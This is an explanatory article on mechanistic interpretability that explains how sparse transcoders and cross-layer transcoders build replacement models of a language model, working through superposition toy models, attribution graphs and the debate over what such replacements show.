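# Replacement models as attempts to build the larger sparse network behind a language model

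## The hypothesis of a larger sparse network

A replacement model is a network that researchers build to stand in for parts of a trained language model in a form that is easier to inspect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the best-known kind at the AI company Anthropic, using transcoders, which are wide networks with only a few units active at a time. Researchers had reason to expect this to work because of the older superposition hypothesis. It holds that a trained network carries many more separate pieces of information than it has neurons by behaving like a noisy, compressed copy of a much larger sparse network, in which each piece would have its own neuron. If the hypothesis holds, a replacement model can be read as an attempt to build that larger network and run it in place of the original.

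The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It begins as the vector that the model stores for the token itself. Every layer then reads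 from it and adds a result back in, and the layers have no other way to pass information to one another.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, while MLP layers work on each position separately. MLP layers are made of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that to the stream. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

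An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and an equal number have yet to read from it. The neurons therefore cannot each have their own dimension.

### Features and superposition

Researchers can inspect every weight in a trained model, but its neurons rarely represent one thing each. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a curve at a particular angle and little else, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. Describing a language model neuron by neuron therefore doesn't separate these properties.

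So the unit of description has to be something other than the neuron, and it is usually called a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the hypothesis its present form. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a protein-folding network might well learn a chemical regularity that nobody yet has a concept for. They settled loosely on a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a neuron of its own. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It also makes the larger network part of the definition, since a feature of the small model is then a neuron in some larger one. The word "feature" is now also used for the learned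 units of a transcoder, and much of the dispute is about whether those are features in the 2022 sense.

Elhage and colleagues further assumed that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. When several features are active, the layer's state is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit rises exponentially with *n*. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. Because these directions overlap a little, reading off one feature also picks up a trace of the others that are active, an effect called interference.

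Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and the features do not interfere. The paper's definition of superposition therefore requires both overlapping directions and a single decoding rule that still recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

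Elhage and colleagues proposed that the networks found in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The hypothetical larger network would have the same features as the real one, but each feature would have its own neuron and would not interfere with the others.

### The toy model

To see whether a network would ever do this, they trained very small ones on artificial data. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, and it represents the activity of the imagined larger network, one entry per feature. Each entry is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The small network has to squeeze *x* into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then get it back:

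h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here *h* is the compressed state, which corresponds to what one would observe in a real model. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction assigned to one feature. The recovery step uses the transpose, *Wᵀ*, because it would undo the compression exactly if the columns were perpendicular and of length 1. The off-diagonal entries of *WᵀW* measure how much each feature's direction overlaps with every other's, and these overlaps are the interference. The bias *b* is a constant added to each reading before the ReLU. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on features that the experimenters marked as important.

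Without the ReLU, the network represents the *m* most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the data. Representing an extra feature would lower the loss, but the interference would raise it by at least as much. With the ReLU, when an input has a single active feature, an overlap that pushes another feature's reading below zero adds no loss, because the ReLU sets that reading to zero. A negative bias can also push small positive errors below zero, so that the ReLU removes them too.

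When all five features were always active, a trained network with two dimensions represented only two of them. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Its five features, numbered 1 to 5 in order, have directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.309 and all other pairs by cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

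Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at size 1. Its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The readings for its two neighbours are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. The readings for the other two features are −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 1 therefore has a reading below its true size, and the inactive features have no false readings.

When features 1 and 3 are active together, they are not neighbours, so each lowers the other's reading to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, and both vanish. Feature 2 lies between them and overlaps with both, so its reading is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, although it is not active.

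| Active features (each at size 1) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the hypothesis, "noisily" means that for some combinations of features the small network loses active features and represents inactive ones as active, rather than just adding small errors to a correct signal. When all five features are active, their directions cancel and the state is identical to that of an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two.

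The sparser the features, the less often this matters. If each of the five features is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is nearly useless. If each is active on 5% of inputs, this happens on about 2.3% of them, and at 1%, on about one input in a thousand. Errors that rare are worth accepting to represent five features where the network had room for two.

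The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues actually obtained have directions somewhat longer than 1, which makes up for the loss to the bias. A length of about 1.2 with a bias of about −0.45 would return a lone feature of size 1 at full strength. But in the collision, features 1 and 3 would still vanish, and the false reading of feature 2 would grow to 0.45.

### Three claims in one

The phrase "simulating a larger sparse network" combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that the model represents more distinct properties, called features, than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. The second is that each step of the model's computation goes from features to other features. The phrase also suggests that the connections between features are sparse, with each feature depending directly on only a few others.

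The toy model above supports the existence of features only by showing that a network can store them this way. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues argued that their account fits observations of them. Their small networks mix clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as real ones do. Their account also predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, which agrees with the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. This evidence is only suggestive, because polysemantic neurons may have another cause. Shi and colleagues cite work showing that they can also arise by chance from initialization, even in networks with more than enough neurons for their features, and note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some researchers now argue that the classic evidence from neurons was entirely misread.

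Elhage and colleagues used a second task to test computing with features, as distinct from storing them. A layer of 40 ReLU neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each needs two, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. On dense data, each trained neuron served a single feature. As the data became sparser, each neuron served more features, until all the neurons were highly polysemantic and the network was approximating many more than 20 absolute values.

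Later experiments showed that such a result can easily mislead. Braun and colleagues had trained a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes the network's advantage to an accident of the design, which mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that handles 50 functions and ignores the rest. A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), removed the mixing and raised the errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them, which penalizes a few large mistakes more than many small ones. According to Shi and colleagues, this network spread each function across 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. So training can produce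 computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss. These are one-layer networks on an artificial task, and language models are trained with neither of these losses.

In theory, too, a network can store many more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for tasks in which a network must work out whether given pairs of features are both present. A layer of width *m* can store exponentially many features in *m*, but a network of that width and fixed depth that must be able to carry out any task in the family can compute only on the order of *m*²/log *m* new ones. If anything similar holds for language models, a count of the features readable from a layer could greatly overstate the size of the network being simulated. Readability is also weak evidence because a suitable linear readout can recover whether any two input features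 are both present even from a random, untrained layer, if the layer is wide enough, and even if nothing in the network uses that information.

The toy models provide almost no evidence about whether connections between features are sparse. "Sparse" can describe how rarely a feature is active or how few other features it connects to, and the experiments varied only the first. The absolute-value task fixed the second by making each output depend on one input. A feature that is active on one token in a million could still have a sizeable weight to every feature in the next layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open whether computation in superposition requires a sparse structure. This matters for understanding a model, because a larger network with a clean neuron for every feature but dense connections between them could be a correct description that nobody can follow.

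In all these toy experiments, the researchers know the larger network because they supplied it. They generated *x* themselves, so they can compare every reading with the true value, and Elhage and colleagues could fairly call the sparse structure the "ground truth" of their networks. With a real language model, researchers do not know *x*. They can record the model's compressed states, the counterpart of *h*, and must infer from them how many features there are, which direction represents each one and when each is active. Reconstructing the recorded states well does not show that the inferred features are correct, because quite different sets of directions can reproduce the same states. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovering a feature's value, identifying its direction and explaining the network's computation as separate achievements, each needing its own evidence.

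## How a replacement model is built

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for inferring features from a model's recorded states. Its single hidden layer is much wider than the state it takes as input, often by a factor of 32 or more (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., *circuit-tracer*, 2025). Researchers train an SAE to reproduce its input while keeping only a few hidden units active, and they treat each hidden unit as a candidate feature.

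SAEs are relevant to the claim that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions. But an SAE outputs a copy of the state it reads, so SAEs do not provide a network that does the model's computation. Even with an SAE at every layer, the model's own neurons would still compute each state from the previous one.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why this is a problem for tracing a computation through an MLP layer. Suppose one SAE describes the state before the layer and another describes the layer's output. A typical SAE feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the link between a feature before the layer and one after it runs through all of them. Researchers can measure that link on one input, but the result holds only for that input. In the paper's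 example, a feature for Polish surnames matters for a later feature on one prompt. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later feature is not.

Their solution was to change what the wide network has to predict. A transcoder reads the same vector as an MLP layer, but researchers train it to predict the layer's output:

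a = ReLU(Eh + b)

ŷ = Da + d

Here *h* is the vector that the MLP layer reads from the residual stream, a compressed state like the *h* of the toy model. The vector *a* lists the activations of the transcoder's features, one per hidden unit, and corresponds to the toy model's *x*. Each feature reads the direction given by its row of the encoder matrix *E* and writes its column of the decoder matrix *D*, scaled by its activation. The constants *b* and *d* are biases, and *ŷ* is the transcoder's reconstruction of the true MLP output *y*.

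The toy model used the same directions for reading and writing. A transcoder learns them separately, because what activates a feature may be quite different from its effect. For example, a feature could read the name of a city and write the name of its country.

Training minimizes

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes any activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a higher λ gives a sparser and less accurate transcoder.

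Because the transcoder bypasses the neurons, connections between features are easy to calculate. For two features at the same token position but in different layers, the direct effect of the earlier feature on the later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, like a weight between two neurons. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between weights and activations, treating a transcoder's encoder as part of the replacement model's weights and an SAE's encoder as only a tool for inferring activations.

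Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. In a blind comparison on one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. The samples are small, but there is no sign in them that predicting the layer's output makes features harder to interpret.

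### The cross-layer transcoder

Researchers now call this design a per-layer transcoder (PLT), because its features write only to the output of their own layer. One PLT per layer can replace all of a model's MLP layers, but the result contains many near-duplicate features. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that a piece of information then fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep amplifying it. With PLTs, this amplification requires a separate feature in each of those layers. The larger sparse network is supposed to have one neuron per feature, so a chain of copies would count the same property many times.

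In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With ℓ for the layer number, the equations are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) h(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each layer has one encoder matrix, *E*(ℓ), and a decoder matrix for every layer it writes to. *D*(2→5), for example, holds what each layer-2 feature adds to the MLP output of layer 5. The reconstruction of layer 5's output is the sum of what the features in layers 1 to 5 write there. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, uses the same equations with a bias added to each.

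JumpReLU sets any input below a threshold to zero and leaves larger inputs unchanged. In the pentagon example, the negative bias that removed the false readings of 0.309 also lowered the true one. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 would remove the false readings and leave the true one at 1. It would not prevent the collision between features 1 and 3, because their readings of 0.191 would become zero while the inactive feature 2 between them would keep its reading of 0.618.

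The training loss again has an error term and a sparsity term:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features *i* in all layers. *Dᵢ* is all the decoder vectors of feature *i* joined into one long vector, and ‖*Dᵢ*‖ is its length. Tanh rises almost linearly from zero and levels off at 1, and the constant *c* sets how soon it levels off. If *c*‖*Dᵢ*‖*aᵢ* is 0.1, the feature adds about 0.1λ to the penalty. At 1 it adds 0.76λ, and from about 3 upwards it adds almost exactly λ, however active it is. For clearly active features the penalty is therefore close to a count, whereas the older penalty doubles when the activation doubles and so pushes strong activations down too.

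The formula includes the decoder length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing any output. Each feature is penalised only once, however many layers it writes to, so the loss favours merging similar features from different layers, even if the underlying model repeats the same step in each layer.

During training, the encoders receive states recorded from the underlying model, and the loss compares only MLP outputs, not the model's next-token predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction, or matching the MLP outputs, from replacement, or matching the whole model's predictions.

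Other ways of enforcing sparsity also work. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind tested several on the small model GPT-2 in a joint replication introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. JumpReLU did best for CLTs but needed careful tuning, and bad settings left many "dead" features that never became active. TopK, which keeps the *K* most active features and sets the rest to zero, fixes the sparsity directly and needs less tuning, but it also leaves many dead features.

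### How large these networks are

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The CLTs for the small model had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total, and those for Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million. Only about a hundred or a few hundred features are active on a typical token. The largest training runs used about 3 billion tokens for the small model and 16 billion for Haiku.

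The first layer of the small model has no MLP, which leaves 17 MLP layers to replace. In the CLT, features at the first of these layers need 17 decoder matrices, features at the second need 16, and so on down to one. That makes 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for a set of PLTs. Both designs also have 17 encoder matrices. With the same number of features, the CLT therefore has 170 large matrices and the PLTs have 34, so the CLT has five times as many weights.

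The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers, so the computation needed for training rises quickly. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the CLT's 16 encoders and 136 decoders contain about 20 billion weights. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 processor-hours, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800.

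In the joint replication, researchers tried to get the benefits of a CLT with fewer weights. One variant, the incremental CLT, gives each feature an encoder in every layer and adds up its activation across layers, so that all features writing to a layer can share decoder weights. On GPT-2, it did about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights. It matched CLTs only after the researchers added a skip connection, a linear shortcut from a layer's input to its output that does not count towards the sparsity penalty. The shortcut also lets part of the computation bypass the sparse features.

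### Running the full replacement model

A trained CLT is a set of matrices, not yet a language model. To turn it into one, Ameisen and colleagues keep the underlying model's token vectors, attention layers and final readout, and replace its MLP neurons with the CLT.

When this full replacement model processes a prompt, the first attention layer runs as usual. The CLT's encoder then reads the residual stream and computes which features are active. Their decoder vectors add up to a substitute MLP output, which is added to the stream. At the next layer, attention runs on this slightly altered stream, and the encoder activates further features. The substitute MLP output there is the sum of what the new and earlier features write to that layer. This continues to the last layer, where the readout assigns probabilities to the next token.

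The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a harder task in the replacement model than in training. During training, its encoders read correct states from the underlying model. In the replacement model, they read states that already contain the CLT's own errors from earlier layers, and the training data included no such states. These errors can also shift the attention patterns, since the attention layers run on the altered stream. With the best CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the underlying model's on about half of the test prompts.

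### The local replacement model

To explain a model's answer to a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model, a version of the replacement model specific to that prompt. They first run the underlying model on the prompt and record its internal states. They then fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The attention patterns are the numbers that determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one. The normalization denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream vector before passing it to a layer, to keep the vector's overall size in a standard range.

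Finally, the replacement model gets an error node at every layer and token position, a constant vector equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the model as "local" to one prompt because the error nodes and attention patterns vary between prompts.

The local replacement model reproduces every internal state and output of the underlying model exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors, so their first MLP layers receive the same input. The reconstruction plus the error node is, by definition, the true output of that layer, so the next layer also receives the same input, and so on through the last layer. On an unchanged prompt, the error nodes are enough for an exact match because identical states produce identical attention patterns, although Barez and colleagues also list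 frozen attention and normalization among the conditions. Researchers need the freezing to make the direct effects of features on one another linear.

A local replacement model matches the original model exactly, however poor its transcoder. A transcoder with random weights would give an exact match, and so would one with no features, since its error nodes would contain the complete MLP outputs. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the larger sparse network exists, or that the learned features resemble its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues likewise caution that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

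### Attribution edges

With attention patterns and denominators frozen, the only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the thresholds of the features themselves. Everything between one feature and the next consists of adding vectors and multiplying them by constants. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore divide the input to any feature exactly among its sources, and they display the result as an attribution graph. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token position, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* in a later layer has the value

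aₛ × Σ eₜ · J(ℓ)dₛ(ℓ)

Here *aₛ* is the activation of *s*, *dₛ*(ℓ) is the vector that *s* writes to the MLP output of layer ℓ, and *eₜ* is the encoder vector of *t*. The sum runs from the layer of *s* to the last layer before that of *t*, because what *s* writes to any of these layers can reach *t*. *J*(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the vector that *t* reads for a small change in the MLP output at layer ℓ and the position of *s*. Since the nonlinear parts are frozen, this matrix is constant for a given prompt. It adds up the direct route along the residual stream and the routes through attention layers. The direct route leaves the vector unchanged except for the fixed normalization, so its share of the edge is *aₛ* times a dot product, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula.

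Routes through other features do not count towards an edge, because they appear in the graph as chains of several edges. To exclude them, researchers treat the MLP outputs as constants when they compute the Jacobian. Hanna and colleagues describe how a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then gives the edges from all sources to one target.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, apart from fixed bias terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before studying it. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

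A example with two-number vectors shows how a transcoder's features and the error node each contribute to the input of a later feature. Suppose an MLP layer's true output is (2.0, 1.0) and the transcoder's reconstruction is (1.7, 1.1). The error node is the difference, (0.3, −0.1). Suppose a feature *t* in the next layer has input weights (1, 2). Ignoring normalization, attention and everything else in the residual stream, the input to *t* from the true output is 1 × 2.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.0. The reconstruction supplies 1 × 1.7 + 2 × 1.1 = 3.9 of this, and the error node supplies 1 × 0.3 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.1.

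The 3.9 splits further into one edge per feature. Suppose two features produced the reconstruction, one with activation 2 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.4), the other with activation 1 and decoder vector (0.5, 0.3). The edge from the first to *t* is 2 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 2.8, and the edge from the second is 1 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 1.1.

| Transcoder | Weights of the reading feature | Supplied by features | Supplied by the error node | Total |
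|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | (1, 2) | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| As in the example | (1, −1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No features at all | (1, 2) | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The second row has the same reconstruction and error, but a feature that reads with weights (1, −1) gets 40% of its input from the error node. How much an error matters therefore depends on both its size and which directions later features read. In the last row, the total is still exactly right, although the transcoder explains nothing.

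The example also shows how the full and local replacement models can differ. If *t* has a threshold of 3.95, it is active in the local replacement model, where its input is 4.0. In the full replacement model, the input is 3.9 because there are no error nodes, so *t* stays inactive and writes nothing to later layers.

### How the parts correspond to the larger sparse network

If the superposition hypothesis is right and training succeeds, most of this construction has a counterpart in the larger sparse network:

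| Larger sparse network | Replacement model |
|---|---|
| A neuron that represents one feature | A hidden unit of the transcoder |
| The activity of that neuron | The unit's activation *aᵢ* |
| What the neuron responds to | The unit's encoder vector and threshold |
| What the neuron contributes to later steps | The unit's decoder vectors |
| A fixed connection between two neurons | The first unit's decoder vectors multiplied by the second unit's encoder vector |
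| The rarity of each feature | The sparsity that the tanh penalty encourages |

The number of neurons in the larger network would be a fact about the underlying model, whereas researchers choose the number of units in a replacement model before training, and some of those units may turn out to be dead. The 30 million features in a CLT for Haiku are therefore not an estimate of how many features Haiku itself has.

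The connections in a replacement model also correspond only loosely to those in the larger sparse network, because the replacement model's units still interact through the underlying model's narrow residual stream and so interfere with one another.

Error nodes have no counterpart in a complete larger network. Its neurons would account for all of every MLP output, so the network would not need a correction copied from the underlying model for each new prompt.

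The attention layers have no counterpart either, because the replacement model keeps the original ones. A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word rather than another.

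Researchers have begun to build sparse replacements for attention too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer in which sparse attention units replace the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLP layers. The paper traces how this model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

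Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers with a multitoken transcoder. Each feature moves information using its own weighted mixture of the original attention patterns, which still come from the underlying model. They also tried adding attention-output SAEs to graphs built from transcoders. In both cases, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled for SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which let them explain attention in terms of features, but the model's original neurons still performed the MLP computation.

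## Four views of what a replacement model shows

Researchers broadly agree on how cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) work, but not on what a successful one would show. One view, partial recovery, is that the larger sparse network is real and a replacement model is an incomplete copy of it. Critics answer that a wide sparse network can match a model's outputs by computing them differently, so a good match may be only imitation. Supporters of native units regard the model's own neurons as the units that carry out its computation and see no need for a larger network. Many researchers also treat the replacement model as an instrument for generating hypotheses to test on the underlying model, whether or not the larger network exists.

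The same people can hold more than one of these views. In their two papers of March 2025, Anthropic's researchers explain their replacement models' errors in terms of partial recovery, concede the main point of the imitation view, and defend the method as an instrument.

### Partial recovery

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of an organism. They warn against taking this comparison too literally, because the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. On this view, a CLT's units serve as "replacement neurons" for a model whose own neurons each mix several concepts.

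On this view, reconstruction errors come mostly from parts of the larger sparse network that the replacement model lacks. Ameisen and colleagues call the computation that their CLTs miss "dark matter". They say CLTs miss it partly because the dictionary, the full set of features that a transcoder has learned, is too small. If Haiku represents more than 30 million concepts, a CLT with 30 million features cannot have a feature for each.

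Larger CLTs should then do better, and they did. As the researchers added features, the replacement model's top prediction agreed with the underlying model's more often. Reconstruction error fell without any rise in the number of active features, and the features scored better on two automated tests of interpretability. A larger dictionary could instead have become more accurate only by using more features at once, or by learning features that nobody could understand. However, the larger CLTs also trained for longer, so their width may not explain all of the improvement.

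### The capital-city case

The best-known case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might go from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, as a person would, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt with their 30-million-feature CLT. They labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related features by hand into "supernodes".

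In the resulting attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the two-step route seems to coexist with something closer to memorization.

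The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's accuracy on Haiku itself. They settled their labels and groups first, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

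Lindsey and colleagues then used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places other than US states needed stronger activation, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

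Some of these results are not independent tests. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a last layer for the intervention and hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at values they set. Features before that layer therefore respond exactly as the graph's direct edges predict, whatever Haiku would otherwise have done. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and give most weight to the effects on Haiku's answers, which are not guaranteed to match the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several last layers and use the one with the largest effect.

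The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step and uses it. It is much weaker evidence for a larger network with a neuron for Texas. "Texas" in the graph is a set of features that people grouped together, and another method that found directions for the two states might have produced the same swap. Lindsey and colleagues also chose this case from their successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

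### Imitation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the Dallas case to show the limits of replacement models. They mainly criticise a newer tool that translates a model's internal states into English, but they find a similar weakness in CLTs. Researchers count a CLT as faithful if its outputs match the original model's, which is a test of behaviour. Two mechanisms that always give the same outputs pass this test equally well, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to model organisms in biology, such as the laboratory mouse. Findings from mice apply to people only where the two are relevantly alike.

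In an extreme case, a transcoder could be a lookup table for its training data. It would have one unit for each distinct vector that the MLP layer reads during training, and each unit would read in the direction of its own vector. If the vectors have equal lengths, as normalization roughly ensures, a unit's own vector produces a higher reading than any other, so a threshold just below that reading keeps the unit inactive on all the others. When active, the unit would write whatever the MLP layer wrote in response to that vector. This transcoder would have no error on its training data and only one active unit per token, which is as sparse as possible. But researchers could build one for any MLP layer, with or without a larger sparse network behind it.

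Real CLTs are far too small to work as lookup tables, since even the largest had hundreds of training tokens for every feature. A lookup table would also be useless on new text. But Ameisen and colleagues saw features become more specific as CLTs grew. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all twelve, but found none. A supporter of partial recovery can reply that the larger network may also have many specialized neurons for "during". That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since almost any degree of splitting would then be consistent with it.

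Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the underlying model's, and would then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope to have made this less likely by training on varied text and by requiring the CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, not just the model's final prediction. Matching every layer leaves less room for the CLT to reach the model's prediction through a different computation, but it can still produce each layer's output differently. For example, a CLT feature at an early layer can write directly to a late one, even where the underlying model works out the same contribution step by step.

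Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions provide better evidence than matching does. In the Dallas case, the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku, not the replacement model. If the CLT had misrepresented Haiku's computation, its predictions would tend to fail in Haiku. But the researchers manipulated the CLT's features, so Šekrst and Geld consider the problem "reduced and not removed".

### Native units

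In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in 2019 helped find the image-model circuit that first suggested superposition. The essay calls this claim a working hypothesis and says that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic evidence.

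Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and grows related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary unless you know how it developed. Under superposition, by contrast, a network may combine features simply because they rarely occur together, so the combination is little evidence of what the features mean.

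Researchers train a replacement model to untangle the original network, and then study the replacement. If Cammarata is right, this is unnecessary because the original was never badly tangled. Cammarata grants that if networks were tangled in this way, there might be no alternative to training a second one.

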